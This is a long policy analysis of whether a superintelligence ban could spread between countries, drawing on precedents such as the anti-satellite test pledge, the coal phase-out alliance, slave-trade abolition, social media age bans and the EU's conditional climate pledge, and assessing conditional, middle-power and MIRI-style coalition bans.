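A country can attract many followers without changing what its rivals do, as happened with the US anti-satellite pledge. In April 2022, the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. That December, the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against it, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*.

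Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* points out that only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever carried out a destructive anti-satellite missile test. Russia, China and India have not pledged to stop. The 37 countries that had followed the United States in making the pledge by January 2025 were promising not to do something they had never done.

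The United States itself gave up little. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) says the announcement formalised what had implicitly been American policy since 2008. Under the pledge, the country can still develop anti-satellite weapons and use them in a war. It can also keep its missile defences, which need almost the same technology, according to Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026). Congress has never made the pledge law, so any president could drop it.

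No country is publicly known to have conducted a destructive test of this type since the pledge, but that is weak evidence that the pledge worked. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts 16 destructive tests since 1968, or about one every three and a half years. At that rate, a gap as long as the one since April 2022 would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

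The rivalry has continued with weapons the pledge does not cover. In December 2026, an American admiral said China had used a weapon from space for the first time, and the US Air Force secretary confirmed that America had also tested weapons in space, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

A superintelligence ban could easily spread in the same way. Dozens of governments with no frontier developer might sign up within a year and win a lopsided vote at the UN, while American and Chinese companies kept developing it. A ban would also be harder to verify than the pledge, because other countries can easily see whether someone has blown up a satellite.

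The Powering Past Coal Alliance is a more encouraging case, but it took much longer. Britain and Canada launched it in 2017 for governments willing to phase out coal power that does not capture its emissions. *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) examines its first 30 national and 22 subnational members. Twenty-four had no coal plants and had built none since the early 2000s. Most of the others were going to close their plants at about the age plants usually close anyway.

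To estimate the alliance's effect, Jewell and colleagues counted only plants that would close earlier than normal. They found that the pledges would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, about 1/150 of what the world's existing coal plants would emit over their remaining lives. The estimate ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 billion tonnes, depending on how long plants would otherwise have run. They also assumed that clean energy would replace the coal, and the estimate would halve if countries used natural gas instead.

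Jewell and colleagues then compared members with non-members, using a statistical model of 69 countries that burn coal for electricity. The countries most likely to join relied less on coal and had more transparent and independent governments. Members were also richer. Jewell and colleagues conclude that a low "entrance fee" may matter more than the benefits of membership. This suggests that making a superintelligence ban easier to join would attract more followers than praising those who join, though an easier ban might also restrict less.

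Some members gave up something substantial. The Netherlands promised to close three coal plants that had opened only in 2015. Germany, which had about as much coal power as all the early members combined, joined in September 2019, with a phase-out plan that included €40 billion for coal regions. South Korea joined in November 2025, although the 2019 model had given it less than a 5% chance of doing so. A group that starts with countries that have little at stake can therefore later gain members that have a lot at stake.

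It is much harder to show that the alliance caused these decisions. Germany drew up its plan before it joined, and wind and solar power were becoming cheaper everywhere. The United States joined in December 2023, but the next administration ordered some ageing coal plants to stay open. World coal capacity grew from roughly 2,000 gigawatts in 2017 to nearly 2,200 at the end of 2024, mostly because of China.

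Coal pledges also leave gaps within member countries. The alliance covers only electricity, and Bi, Bauer and Jewell (2023) warn in *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum* that other sectors could free-ride. A steelworks, for example, can buy coal that power stations no longer want. A superintelligence ban that limited only large training runs would have a similar gap, since companies could use the spare chips to develop better algorithms.

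If superintelligence is two years away, as in the example, the most relevant number is how long it took to recruit large coal users. Germany took almost two years to join, and South Korea took eight. Cheap solar power also made coal easier to give up each year, and AI has had no equivalent.

### When the largest participant went first

Denmark was the first European power to ban its subjects from the transatlantic slave trade. It announced the ban in 1792 but delayed it until 1803, and in the meantime lent planters money to buy more enslaved people. Britain and the United States passed their own bans in 1807.

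Denmark banned the slave trade before Britain and the United States did, but it probably had much less influence on them than the order suggests. British abolitionists had been campaigning since 1787. The US Constitution, written that year, prevented Congress from banning slave imports before 1808, and Congress acted as soon as it could. Danish officials acted partly because they expected Britain to abolish the trade soon. Crediting the first country with every later ban therefore overestimates its influence. Denmark's long notice period would also be risky for a superintelligence ban, because announcing the ban years ahead gives developers a reason to hurry.

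Britain is a better comparison for the United States. Its ships carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). Britain expected other countries to follow its ban on the slave trade quickly, but they did not. Slave traders switched to the flags of countries that still tolerated the trade, and a frontier AI developer might similarly relocate to a country without a ban.

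Kaufmann and Pape write that the slave trade continued almost unabated, but their figures suggest a moderate fall, from 771,000 people imported in the 1790s to an average of 525,000 shipped per decade from 1811 to 1850. If nobody had taken over Britain's share, about 370,000 a decade would have remained. The periods and measures don't match exactly, but other traders seem to have replaced a large part of what Britain gave up.

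They estimate that the effort cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The items they list add up to 1.95%, so the estimate is only precise enough to say "nearly 2%". Naval patrols, diplomacy and legal work account for only 0.05%. Most of the cost came from lost trade, including 0.55% from the slave trade and the goods that supplied it. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly from disease. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while competing slave economies more than tripled theirs.

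Britain's example alone did not end the slave trade. Britain also bribed and threatened other governments, searched their ships, and fought a short war with Brazil in 1850. Under British coercion, Brazil began to enforce its own ban that year and Cuba did the same in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80% of the eventual reduction in the trade to direct British efforts and the rest to independent French and American decisions.

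After banning superintelligence, the United States, unlike New Zealand, could use its control over chips, finance and military support to press other countries to follow, much as Britain pressed them to end the slave trade. Even with the world's strongest navy, Britain needed 60 years, which would be far too slow if another country were only months from superintelligence. The scarcity of chips might help an American ban, since developers could not replace their equipment as easily as slave traders could sail under another country's flag.

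The British case also shows why a country might accept a high cost. Kaufmann and Pape argue that religious campaigners saw the slave trade as part of a wider corruption in English society, and that they gained power when a mainstream faction needed their support. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols and found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols. If this carries over, foreign governments are more likely to pass a costly AI ban because it is part of a domestic cause, such as protecting jobs, than because another country has set a good example.

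### Why age limits for social media spread faster

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) reports that by October 2026, more than 60 countries were formally exploring restrictions, but only seven, including Australia, had bans in force. Counts vary with the definition. In July, *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported an AFP tally of more than 20 countries with measures planned or passed, including five with restrictions in force.

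Even seven bans in ten months is fast for international policy. This is the best precedent here for a small first mover, because it shows that a country with a tiny share of an activity can start a trend. But some governments would have acted anyway. China had restricted children's access before Australia did, and Jonathan Haidt's 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* had already spread the idea of an under-16 limit around the world. Parents in many countries were worried about the same apps.

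The more important difference is that a social media ban can protect a country's own children whatever other countries do. If France's ban works, French children benefit even if German children keep their accounts. A superintelligence ban protects almost nobody unless it delays the developers who are closest to building it. A government that copies New Zealand's AI law therefore gets little for its own citizens, and will be less willing to accept the law's drawbacks than those of an age limit.

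Australia also gave other governments evidence about enforcement, much of it discouraging. Perrino, citing Australian government research and a medical journal study, reports that more than 80% of under-16s were still using social media accounts in the first few months. Only 7% of children said they used a VPN, a tool that disguises a user's location, to get around the rules. Most didn't need one because simpler tricks worked. Regulators elsewhere now know that blocking VPNs would not solve the problem. They could learn this only because millions of children in Australia were using the apps it banned. A small state's superintelligence ban would not produce similar evidence, because nobody there would put it to the test.

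Malaysia had a harder time than Australia. It planned to make companies check government identity documents, but postponed the rule from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to comply. A country with weak bargaining power might also postpone an AI law that American companies disliked.

### Signs that a ban is not spreading

The number of countries that follow is a poor measure of progress. If the United States has not joined and is still on course for month 24, their laws have caused no delay so far.

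If one country with something to lose joins a ban, that is better evidence that others will follow than if twenty countries with nothing to lose join. Germany's entry into the coal alliance was a better sign of the alliance's prospects than Tuvalu's. For a superintelligence ban, the equivalents of Germany's entry would be Britain closing part of Google DeepMind, or the Netherlands and Japan agreeing to restrict supplies. If all the followers after a year resemble New Zealand, the ban is probably attracting only governments that give up nothing by joining.

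Some countries may copy a law's name but not its restrictions. In June, The Irish Times' *What steps have other countries taken to protect children online?* (2026) described Canada as banning social media for under-16s, but Perrino treats Canada's proposed law as an alternative to a ban because it focuses on making services safer. Safer design may be a better policy, but counting Canada's law as a ban would overstate how many countries are following Australia. Similarly, a government could pass a "superintelligence ban" that only required companies to publish a safety plan. Analysts should compare what each law forbids, when the prohibition begins, who can enforce it, and whether it covers precursors to superintelligence.

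Analysts should also look for work that has moved just outside the rules. Slave traders sailed under different flags, and countries competing over satellites turned to other weapons. Frontier developers might register subsidiaries abroad, split a large training run into smaller ones, or stop using the word "superintelligence".

The arguments American and Chinese officials make about a ban are another sign, and they may change before any law does. If American opponents of a ban stopped citing China, or Chinese officials asked the first country how its inspections worked, a joint ban would have become more likely even if no more countries had followed. Either change would be much more encouraging than a large UN majority for a ban that the United States and China both opposed.

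It helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a small state's ban is the kind that spreads, which would add five percentage points to the chance of a joint ban, and an 80% chance that it adds nothing. The expected rise is one percentage point, worth about a week. If the ban is the kind that spreads, there is a 50% chance that the government of a country hosting part of a frontier laboratory will back a similar law within a year. Otherwise, there is a 5% chance that one will do so for its own reasons.

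If a host government backs a similar law within a year, the chance that the ban is the kind that spreads to other countries rises from 20% to 71%, and its expected value rises to about 26 days. If none does, the chance falls to 12% and the expected value to about four days.

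## Making the ban conditional or joint

A government that can't bear the losses from banning superintelligence alone could pass a conditional ban, which takes effect only when other countries adopt the same rule. Or it could find partners and pass a ban together with them. Both options are meant to spare it those losses when a ban would achieve nothing. But other countries may never meet the condition, or the partners may control too little frontier development for a joint ban to matter.

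### What a trigger changes

A conditional ban costs almost nothing, and does not delay superintelligence, until other countries meet its condition. If the United States passed a ban conditional on China's, American developers would keep working until China passed a matching law, and then both countries would stop. In the earlier example, this would delay superintelligence by 24 months.

An unconditional American ban would delay superintelligence by an expected 7.8 months, counting the 10% chance that China follows. A conditional ban, once passed, would do better only if China had at least a 33% chance of accepting it. But it would probably be easier to get through Congress. If its chance of passing were 20%, compared with the 5% assumed for an unconditional ban, it would produce more expected delay as long as China's chance of accepting was above 8%.

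China also has more reason to accept a conditional ban than to follow an unconditional one. An unconditional American ban would let China keep developing superintelligence without American competition, whereas under a conditional ban American developers would stop only when China did.

In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, when the leader is 0.1 ahead and has paused, the laggard will pause too only if a catastrophe is at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. But if the two states must either both pause or both race, both prefer to pause, however mild the catastrophe, because pausing removes the 15% risk of losing control and leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged.

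A permanent ban is harder to agree on, because both countries give up any chance of winning the race. Suppose each government thinks a world without superintelligence is no better than losing the race safely. With the same numbers, the laggard would accept a permanent joint ban if a catastrophe were at least 1.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader would need a ratio of at least 4.1, because it gives up a better chance of winning. So the United States, as the leader, might be harder to persuade than China.

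All this assumes that the promises are binding. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, propose binding promises of this kind for climate policy. They argue that countries free-ride under the Paris Agreement because most national pledges are unconditional.

Making the ban conditional would do little for New Zealand, where a ban would cost almost nothing anyway, but it could be more useful to Britain. A British law that took effect when the United States passed a ban would stop American developers from moving to London. It would keep four or five of the roughly 15 days of direct delay expected from an unconditional British ban, and Britain would avoid nearly all of the £4.5 billion annual cost unless the United States acted.

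### Choosing the terms

The drafters first have to decide who must join. In the example, bans in every country except the United States gain nothing, so the trigger has to require an American ban. Naming the United States and China is simpler than requiring a share of world compute, though a share might look more neutral. The United States has 72% of compute, China has 10% and other countries have 18%. Countries could not reach an 80% threshold without the United States, but they could reach it without China if the United States joined along with countries holding just under half of the remaining 18%. Only a threshold above 90% would guarantee that China was included, and it would also give several smaller countries a chance to hold out.

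Requiring a long list of countries to ratify a treaty can block it for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. It is still not in force, and the holdouts include the United States and China, which never ratified it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet by 2025 only India, Pakistan and North Korea had openly tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened, and its monitoring stations were already working. An agreement can therefore be useful even if the conditions for it to take effect haven't been met. But the great powers could stop testing without giving up much because they already had working weapons, whereas American developers would be giving up superintelligence before they had built it.

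The law also has to define what counts as joining. Otherwise, two conditional bans could each require the other to take effect first, and neither ever would. A 1925 convention on the arms trade failed in this way, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control. The convention needed 14 ratifications and received 16, but it never took effect because many countries had made their ratification conditional on others'. An American law could avoid this by counting a Chinese law as a match if its only unmet condition was the American law taking effect. Both could then take effect on the same day. The two laws would also have to forbid the same work, or one country could meet the condition with a law that didn't stop any work.

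Somebody has to certify that the other country has complied. If this were the president's job, a president who opposed the ban could block it indefinitely. An independent agency would have less reason to refuse, but might not have access to secret intelligence. A compromise would be to set a deadline and list conditions that outsiders can check, such as the closure of named training sites and the admission of inspectors. The ban would start automatically at the deadline unless Congress voted that the conditions had not been met.

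Withdrawal terms are harder to set because they have to protect against opposite dangers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice. Finke considers the case where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match its members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members unable to respond in time.

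MIRI is more concerned about a member that leaves to race. Under its draft treaty, a departing country would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and other countries could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would find these terms hard to accept. In Gan's scenario, a secret Chinese programme that began a year into a joint pause would catch up in 8.6 months, so China would overtake the United States while the United States was still giving up its chips.

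### The European Union's offer of a deeper cut

In March 2007, EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU took this offer to the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009 but never adopted the higher target.

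The EU's offer was too small to change what the United States or China did. The EU produced about 13% of the world's emissions, so the extra cut came to roughly 1.5% of the world total. Sandbag (2016), a climate campaign group, says the offer was not attractive enough to either country, while Japan, Mexico and Brazil chose higher targets without waiting for the EU. A conditional British ban would also offer Washington and Beijing too little. An American ban would offer China far more, because it would stop the developers China is racing against.

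Skovgaard (2013), in *The Limits of Entrapment*, interviewed senior officials and found that the governments had also left the condition's terms "comparable" and "adequately" undefined. At Copenhagen, EU members agreed that the other countries' offers fell short, so the vagueness caused no dispute about whether they had met the condition. But it meant that no foreign government could know what offer would be enough.

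The decision also belonged to the governments that would have to pay. The British, French and Spanish leaders wanted to adopt the 30% target anyway, to rescue the negotiations. Germany's Angela Merkel wanted the United States to improve its offer first. The prime ministers of Poland and Sweden and the president of the European Commission were opposed. The summit ended before they could agree. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated the final accord among themselves, which embarrassed the Europeans who had argued that setting a good example would give the EU influence.

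The cost was not obviously prohibitive. The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) estimated that raising the target from 20% to 30% would cost another €33 billion in 2020, or 0.2% of output. The recession had made cutting emissions cheaper, so the total cost of reaching 30% would be €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the EU had originally expected to pay for 20%. Countries producing some 80% of the world's emissions had made pledges at Copenhagen, but the Commission called the conditions for the higher target "clearly not met".

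By then the politics had changed. Skovgaard explains that in 2007 leaders settled the target in about two months, before finance and industry ministries could study it closely, and nobody wanted to be the one who objected. After 2009 those ministries were fully involved, and the recession had strengthened them. In June 2011, Poland alone blocked a statement that mentioned a 25% cut. The EU's emissions had fallen about 24% by 2019 and, partly because of the pandemic, about 31% by 2020, so the higher target may have been easier to meet than its opponents feared.

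A government could copy the two-part structure by banning the final step to superintelligence immediately and restricting precursors only when others do. This resembles what Leahy and Alfour want for the United States. But some Commission officials feared from the start that a split target would leave the EU stuck at 20%, and it did. A country could similarly get stuck banning only the final step.

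Conditional pledges may not persuade foreign voters either. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) surveyed more than 10,000 people in ten countries, including the United States and China, asking how much their own country should cut emissions after hearing about a foreign country's hypothetical pledge. Respondents wanted larger cuts only when the pledge was unconditional and more ambitious than what they had initially preferred, and even then the effect was small. In another experiment, people in most countries wanted their government to attach conditions only on top of an already ambitious unconditional pledge.

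The survey is good evidence against using a conditional ban to inspire the public abroad. It's weaker evidence about bargaining between governments, especially over a technology with military uses, where a rival's promise to stop matters much more than it does for emissions.

A conditional ban is probably failing if the countries it names show no interest in meeting the condition. At Copenhagen, no other government asked the EU to raise its emissions cut to 30%. If Chinese officials never asked what inspections would satisfy the American law, or American officials never wrote down an answer, the condition would do little more than let the United States support a ban without being bound by one.

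### A joint ban by middle powers

In 2025, Amadori and co-authors proposed an agreement that countries other than the United States and China could start. They argue that these countries can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. Without an agreement, their main option is to ally with a superpower and hope that it will respect their independence after it wins. The proposal calls this a "Vassal's Wager".

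The agreement is both a joint ban and a conditional one, because it would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a country could sign without giving up much or provoking Washington, and each new signature would show the others that they were not alone.

Members would limit exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would also decide in advance which kinds of AI research were too dangerous and set a penalty for each. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

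The members would impose each penalty together so that no member would face retaliation alone. Amadori and co-authors hope one superpower will eventually join to weaken the other, leaving the last holdout isolated.

This table shows which groups could reach the thresholds, using 2025 populations and GDP at market exchange rates:

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both thresholds? |
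|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 7% | 3% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| The second group plus India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The second group plus Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria, Mexico and South Africa | 36% | 21% | Yes |

The EU and India could meet both the GDP and population thresholds by themselves. Rich democracies easily reach the GDP threshold but have far too few people, so they need either India or several other populous countries. This would give India great bargaining power, although it makes almost nothing that frontier developers can't buy elsewhere.

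The thresholds also leave out the chip supply chain. The four main supplier countries fall far short of both, although they could slow frontier developers more than any other group on the list. The EU and India would control ASML but not Taiwan's factories or South Korea's memory chips. A better trigger might add a third condition, such as requiring at least two of the four suppliers to join.

Such an agreement might delay American developers by about half a year at most if the United States and China continued developing superintelligence, judging by the earlier estimates for a South Korean or Dutch cut-off.

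### Keeping the members together

There is no world government to force countries to keep their promises, so an agreement lasts only if each member would rather stay than leave. Barrett (1994) used two models of environmental agreements to show that this requirement greatly limits what such agreements can achieve when many countries are involved.

For example, say ten countries can each join a programme of sanctions. Joining costs a country 1, and each country that joins gives all ten a benefit of 0.3. If all ten join, each has a net gain of 2. But a country that leaves still gets 2.7 from the other nine and pays nothing, so leaving is better until only four members are left. The programme is stable at four because if one more country quit, the other three would each get 0.9 at a cost of 1, so they would stop too and the one that quit would get nothing.

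A minimum membership rule doesn't solve this by itself. The ten could agree to cancel the sanctions if anyone left, but the remaining nine would each gain 1.7 from continuing them, so they would be tempted to ignore the rule. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett's prediction as a choice between agreements that are "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

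Not all economists accept that large agreements must be weak. Karp and Simon (2012) found that the usual result depends on the particular formulas in earlier models, and that large groups can be stable even when cooperation is very valuable. The example above uses one of the simplest formulas, so the number four shouldn't be taken literally.

Penalties for outsiders can also hold a large group together. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.7 would make leaving worse than staying, so all ten would remain. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) reached a similar conclusion with a model of climate policy. The only stable groups without penalties made minimal emissions cuts, but small trade penalties on outsiders could sustain a large group that made large cuts.

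This partly supports the trade restrictions in the middle-power agreement. Nordhaus considered a uniform tariff on imports from outsiders. According to *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015), a low tariff attracted many members as long as the group's target carbon price was no more than $50 a ton. A group that demands more from its members needs a larger penalty, and the United States would give up more than any other country by joining a ban.

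The United States sells about $1 trillion of goods a year to the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia, a little over 3% of its output. If all seven stopped buying and half of the affected production found no other use, the United States would lose about 1.7% of output a year. That is more than the 1% estimated for the first year of an American ban, but far less than the 23.5 years of income that superintelligence was worth to the official in the earlier example, who saw a 5% chance of extinction. An embargo would therefore sway only officials whose estimate of the risk was already very close to the break-even point.

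Politicians worry more about immediate losses than this calculation implies, so sanctions might still strengthen the American opponents of a race. But sanctions would have little effect on a president who thought victory was two years away. Amadori and co-authors concede that even complete isolation might not deter a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach, which is why they include the right to self-defence. However, many likely members depend on American forces for their defence, so a threat to attack American data centres would be hard to believe, and it could start a war if Washington did believe it.

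### How Washington could break up the agreement

A critic of the proposal pointed out that the United States could approach the members one at a time, offering each a deal or threatening it until leaving looked attractive. One of the co-authors called this a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. The co-author added that the agreement would need governments that deeply believed in the danger. A government that expected even the best outcome to leave its country under permanent American control would be hard to buy off.

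Conviction would help, but heavy exit penalties could discourage countries from joining and would punish a partner already under American pressure. A compensation fund might work better, because countries that impose sanctions together don't automatically share the retaliation. If Washington imposed $100 billion of losses on the Netherlands alone, the Dutch would lose about 7.5% of a year's output. Spread across the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, the same loss would be about 0.25% of their combined annual output. The other members would have to agree in advance to pay, and then do so every time. Such a fund would greatly improve a supplier's ability to withstand retaliation, which is the hardest of Dylan's three conditions for the Dutch to meet.

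EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 member governments, so the United States would have to win over only one to block them. If each government had just a 2% chance of refusing in a given year, there would be a 42% chance that at least one would. Poland's lone objection in 2011 shows that a single government is sometimes willing to block the others.

The United States can also offer other countries access to frontier AI. Forethought advises middle powers to supply the Americans with chips and diplomatic support in return for guaranteed access. It also advises them to demand a pause if the United States seems to be heading for total dominance, but warns that Washington may refuse. A country can't easily promise to keep supplying chips in return for access and also threaten to withhold them, so every access deal would weaken the proposed agreement.

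Recent diplomacy has mostly favored the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and AI systems. France opposed EU membership at first, but the EU joined in June 2026.

Middle powers have also struggled to keep support for much weaker texts. They started a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's statement, including the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the second, including the United States but not China. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reported in February that 40 countries had endorsed the third, without either superpower. More may have signed since, and RSIS thinks the process can still be useful. But if countries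 hesitate to sign a statement without the superpowers, they are much less likely to impose an embargo on the superpowers.

The first signs that the agreement was falling apart would probably appear before any member left. Members might ask for exemptions for American cloud services or negotiate separate access to American models. They might also sign the agreement but never pass the laws needed to impose its penalties. One supplier country passing such a law and paying into a compensation fund would be better evidence that the agreement would hold than ten more signatures.

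### A coalition that includes a great power

MIRI's Technical Governance Team agrees that a ban can work before every country has joined, but would start with stronger members. It argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and stop dangerous projects elsewhere. It says the United States and China would "necessarily" be key members, along with suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

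Under the MIRI draft, members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would move their AI chips to monitored sites, track new chips and forbid research that led towards superintelligence. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement.

Most of the other rules are meant to stop relocation. Outsiders could not buy advanced chips or chipmaking machines, or rent members' chips for forbidden work. A citizen of a member country who went abroad to do banned research could face arrest, while researchers who stayed would be offered funded positions in safer work. Countries that joined could use the coalition's compute for permitted purposes, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions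 to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

The example roughly shows how much depends on American membership. In the first two rows below, suppliers stop the growth of compute outside the coalition in month 6, and research speed again rises with the square root of compute.

| Coalition | Who finishes first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers, without the United States or China | The United States, in month 29.6 | 5.6 months |
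| The United States and the suppliers, without China | China, in month 40.6 | 16.6 months |
| The United States and China, with no control over relocation | Another country, in month 40 | 16 months |
| The United States, China and the suppliers, with no relocation | Another country, in month 48 | 24 months |

Adding the United States to a group of suppliers triples the delay. The longer delay is probably an overestimate, because China makes some of its own chips and could smuggle in others. Even so, an American ban backed by the suppliers might achieve about as much as an American and Chinese ban that let developers move elsewhere. This matters if China refuses to join, since the United States already has some influence over all four suppliers. But once China's compute stopped growing, China would have a stronger reason to seize Taiwan's factories or disrupt them so that nobody else could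 use them.

If both great powers joined the ban, the suppliers would mainly help by keeping other countries behind. MIRI estimates that an American pause would gain about six months, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement would gain a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These estimates are close to the 6 and 24 months in the example. Chip controls could make the joint pause gain more time, since outsiders would have trouble replacing their chips as they wore out.

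Better algorithms could gradually undo this advantage. A country with 1% of the world's compute would need methods 72 times as efficient to match what the whole United States can do now. If its efficiency doubled every year, this would take about six years. MIRI accepts that algorithmic progress could eventually defeat the controls, so it also wants to ban research on algorithms. That ban would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, because a small team can work on algorithms without a large data centre.

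A pact between the United States and China as founding members avoids much of the free-rider problem in Barrett's models. A small country can benefit from a climate agreement without joining it, but the United States could not free-ride on a Chinese ban by building superintelligence itself, because both countries would lose the ban's protection as soon as either resumed development. Either might still cheat to win the race, so the agreement depends more on inspections than on attracting many members.

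MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. These cases show that rivals can cooperate against a common enemy despite deep distrust. But the Soviet Union joined the Allies after Germany had invaded it, and a superintelligence ban would have to start before any attack. MIRI admits that some people will not see the threat as clear or external, and expects it to become clearer with time. The threat may become clearer, but waiting for better evidence gives developers time to get closer to superintelligence.

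The partial coalition therefore deals well with countries that stay outside after the leading powers have stopped. But the plan doesn't include a way to make the leading powers stop, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. If the United States refuses, most of the world's AI compute will be outside the coalition from the start.

The coalition could also become a way for the United States to win the race. Washington already restricts chip sales to China, and could easily ask allies for tighter controls while promising to limit its own developers later. An early sign of this would be export controls taking effect first while American training runs continued above the agreed limit. China would then have good reason to think that the coalition existed to hold it back.
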